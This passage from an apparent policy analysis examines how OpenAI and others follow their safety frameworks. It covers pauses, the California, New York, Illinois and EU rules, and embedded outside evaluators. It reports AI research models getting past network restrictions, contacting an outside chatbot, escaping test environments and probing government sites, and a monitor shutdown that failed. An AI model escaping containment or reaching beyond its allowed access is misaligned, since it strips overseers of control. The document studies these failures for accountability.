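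The two-week pause was mostly OpenAI's own choice, as was an earlier decision to suspend staff access to a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the suspension came after the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research from such precautions, and estimates that the new monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

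The September pause followed an incident in which a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The company said it had "decided to pause" other work until it had confirmed the repair and run its own attacks on the system again (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). It abandoned the affected run and planned to train a new model from scratch. If the model was as capable as Astra, the framework required adequate safeguards during its development, and one of them had failed. But pausing all comparable work went further than the framework clearly requires.

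OpenAI did worse with a more specific promise. In August, it said it would pause an activity after a severe alert unless staff could rule it a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 20 September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Assuming this was the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI missed its deadline about a month after publishing it. Outsiders could identify the failure because the promise set a time limit and OpenAI published the timings.

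OpenAI's discretion thus made it more cautious in some cases than its framework strictly required. That is to its credit, but a promise matters most when a company would rather break it, and these pauses lasted days or weeks while the break-ins were causing public alarm. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), but it has not said what would make it stop for a year.

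### What does the law add?

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes part of a company's own policy a legal duty. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 are similar and take effect at the start of 2027. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

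| Measure | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Civil penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | Independent auditors check companies each year |
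| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, keep models secure | The European Commission can test models, restrict sales and fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

None of these laws specifies a capability that requires stronger safeguards. Their numerical thresholds, such as the amount of computing used in training, mostly determine which companies and models they cover. Each company still sets its own capability thresholds.

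The laws do define the harm that companies have to consider. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with the California law and the EU code, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. A theft as large as the $1.5 billion one from Bybit would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's. If 50,000 ransomware attacks cost $5 million each, they would meet only OpenAI's definition, because the total is $250 billion but no single attack comes near $1 billion.

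Yet OpenAI barely changed its thresholds to fit the lower level of harm. In the legal document, the second of three tiers for hacking closely matches the High threshold, and the top tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. A model might plausibly help someone steal $1 billion before it could find zero-days in many hardened systems. The law requires OpenAI to consider such a theft but lets it decide which abilities would make one likely.

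The EU code also asks companies to consider harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to deal with it by monitoring use after release.

A law that binds companies to their own promises can discourage them from promising much. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a legal compliance document separate from their older safety policies. OpenAI says its older framework includes practices that go beyond the law, so it isn't clear that California could enforce the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. Companies may have good reasons for keeping two documents, since legal definitions differ from place to place. But keeping two also lets a company put its boldest promises in the document where breaking them has the lightest consequences.

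The European Commission has the strongest powers, because it can reject a company's judgement and restrict sales of a model. It is less certain how far those powers apply before a model is released. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

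In June 2026, the US government used an export control to take Claude Fable 5 off the market, without applying a capability threshold. It never published its reasons, and Anthropic could not have checked beforehand whether its model would pass. In August the administration was still working out its rules for reviewing models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

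Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to put internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps follow from the voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. They concern how a company organises its safety work and do not specify what a model may be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards.

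OpenAI itself has asked for firmer rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements based on capability. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits would change over time. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on requiring proof before each step, which would constrain developers if someone else judged the proof. The criticism applies more to limits that the companies can keep moving.

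### Outsiders inside the companies

Since October 2026, six staff from the testing organisation METR have had much the same access to Anthropic as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

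The comparison with banks is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR is a nonprofit with no legal authority over Anthropic. Its influence depends on what it publishes and whether anyone acts on it. Still, regular access is much better than testing a finished model for a few days before launch. Someone who can read internal records might not have to wait for the company to disclose that its staff had dismissed an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

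In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI says the four will publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The scope of an outside investigation can matter as much as the right to publish its findings. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research, for example, excluded the company's safeguards from their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own framework is similarly limited, because the company could pass even if the framework is weak.

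Delays could also make a report much less useful. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing its Critical rating, so if an assessor's objections had been delayed by even a week, they would have arrived after the release. OpenAI could still withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards then, but customers would already depend on the model and the company would be earning money from it. An assessor's findings would have more influence if OpenAI had to publish them, or at least a summary, before releasing the model.
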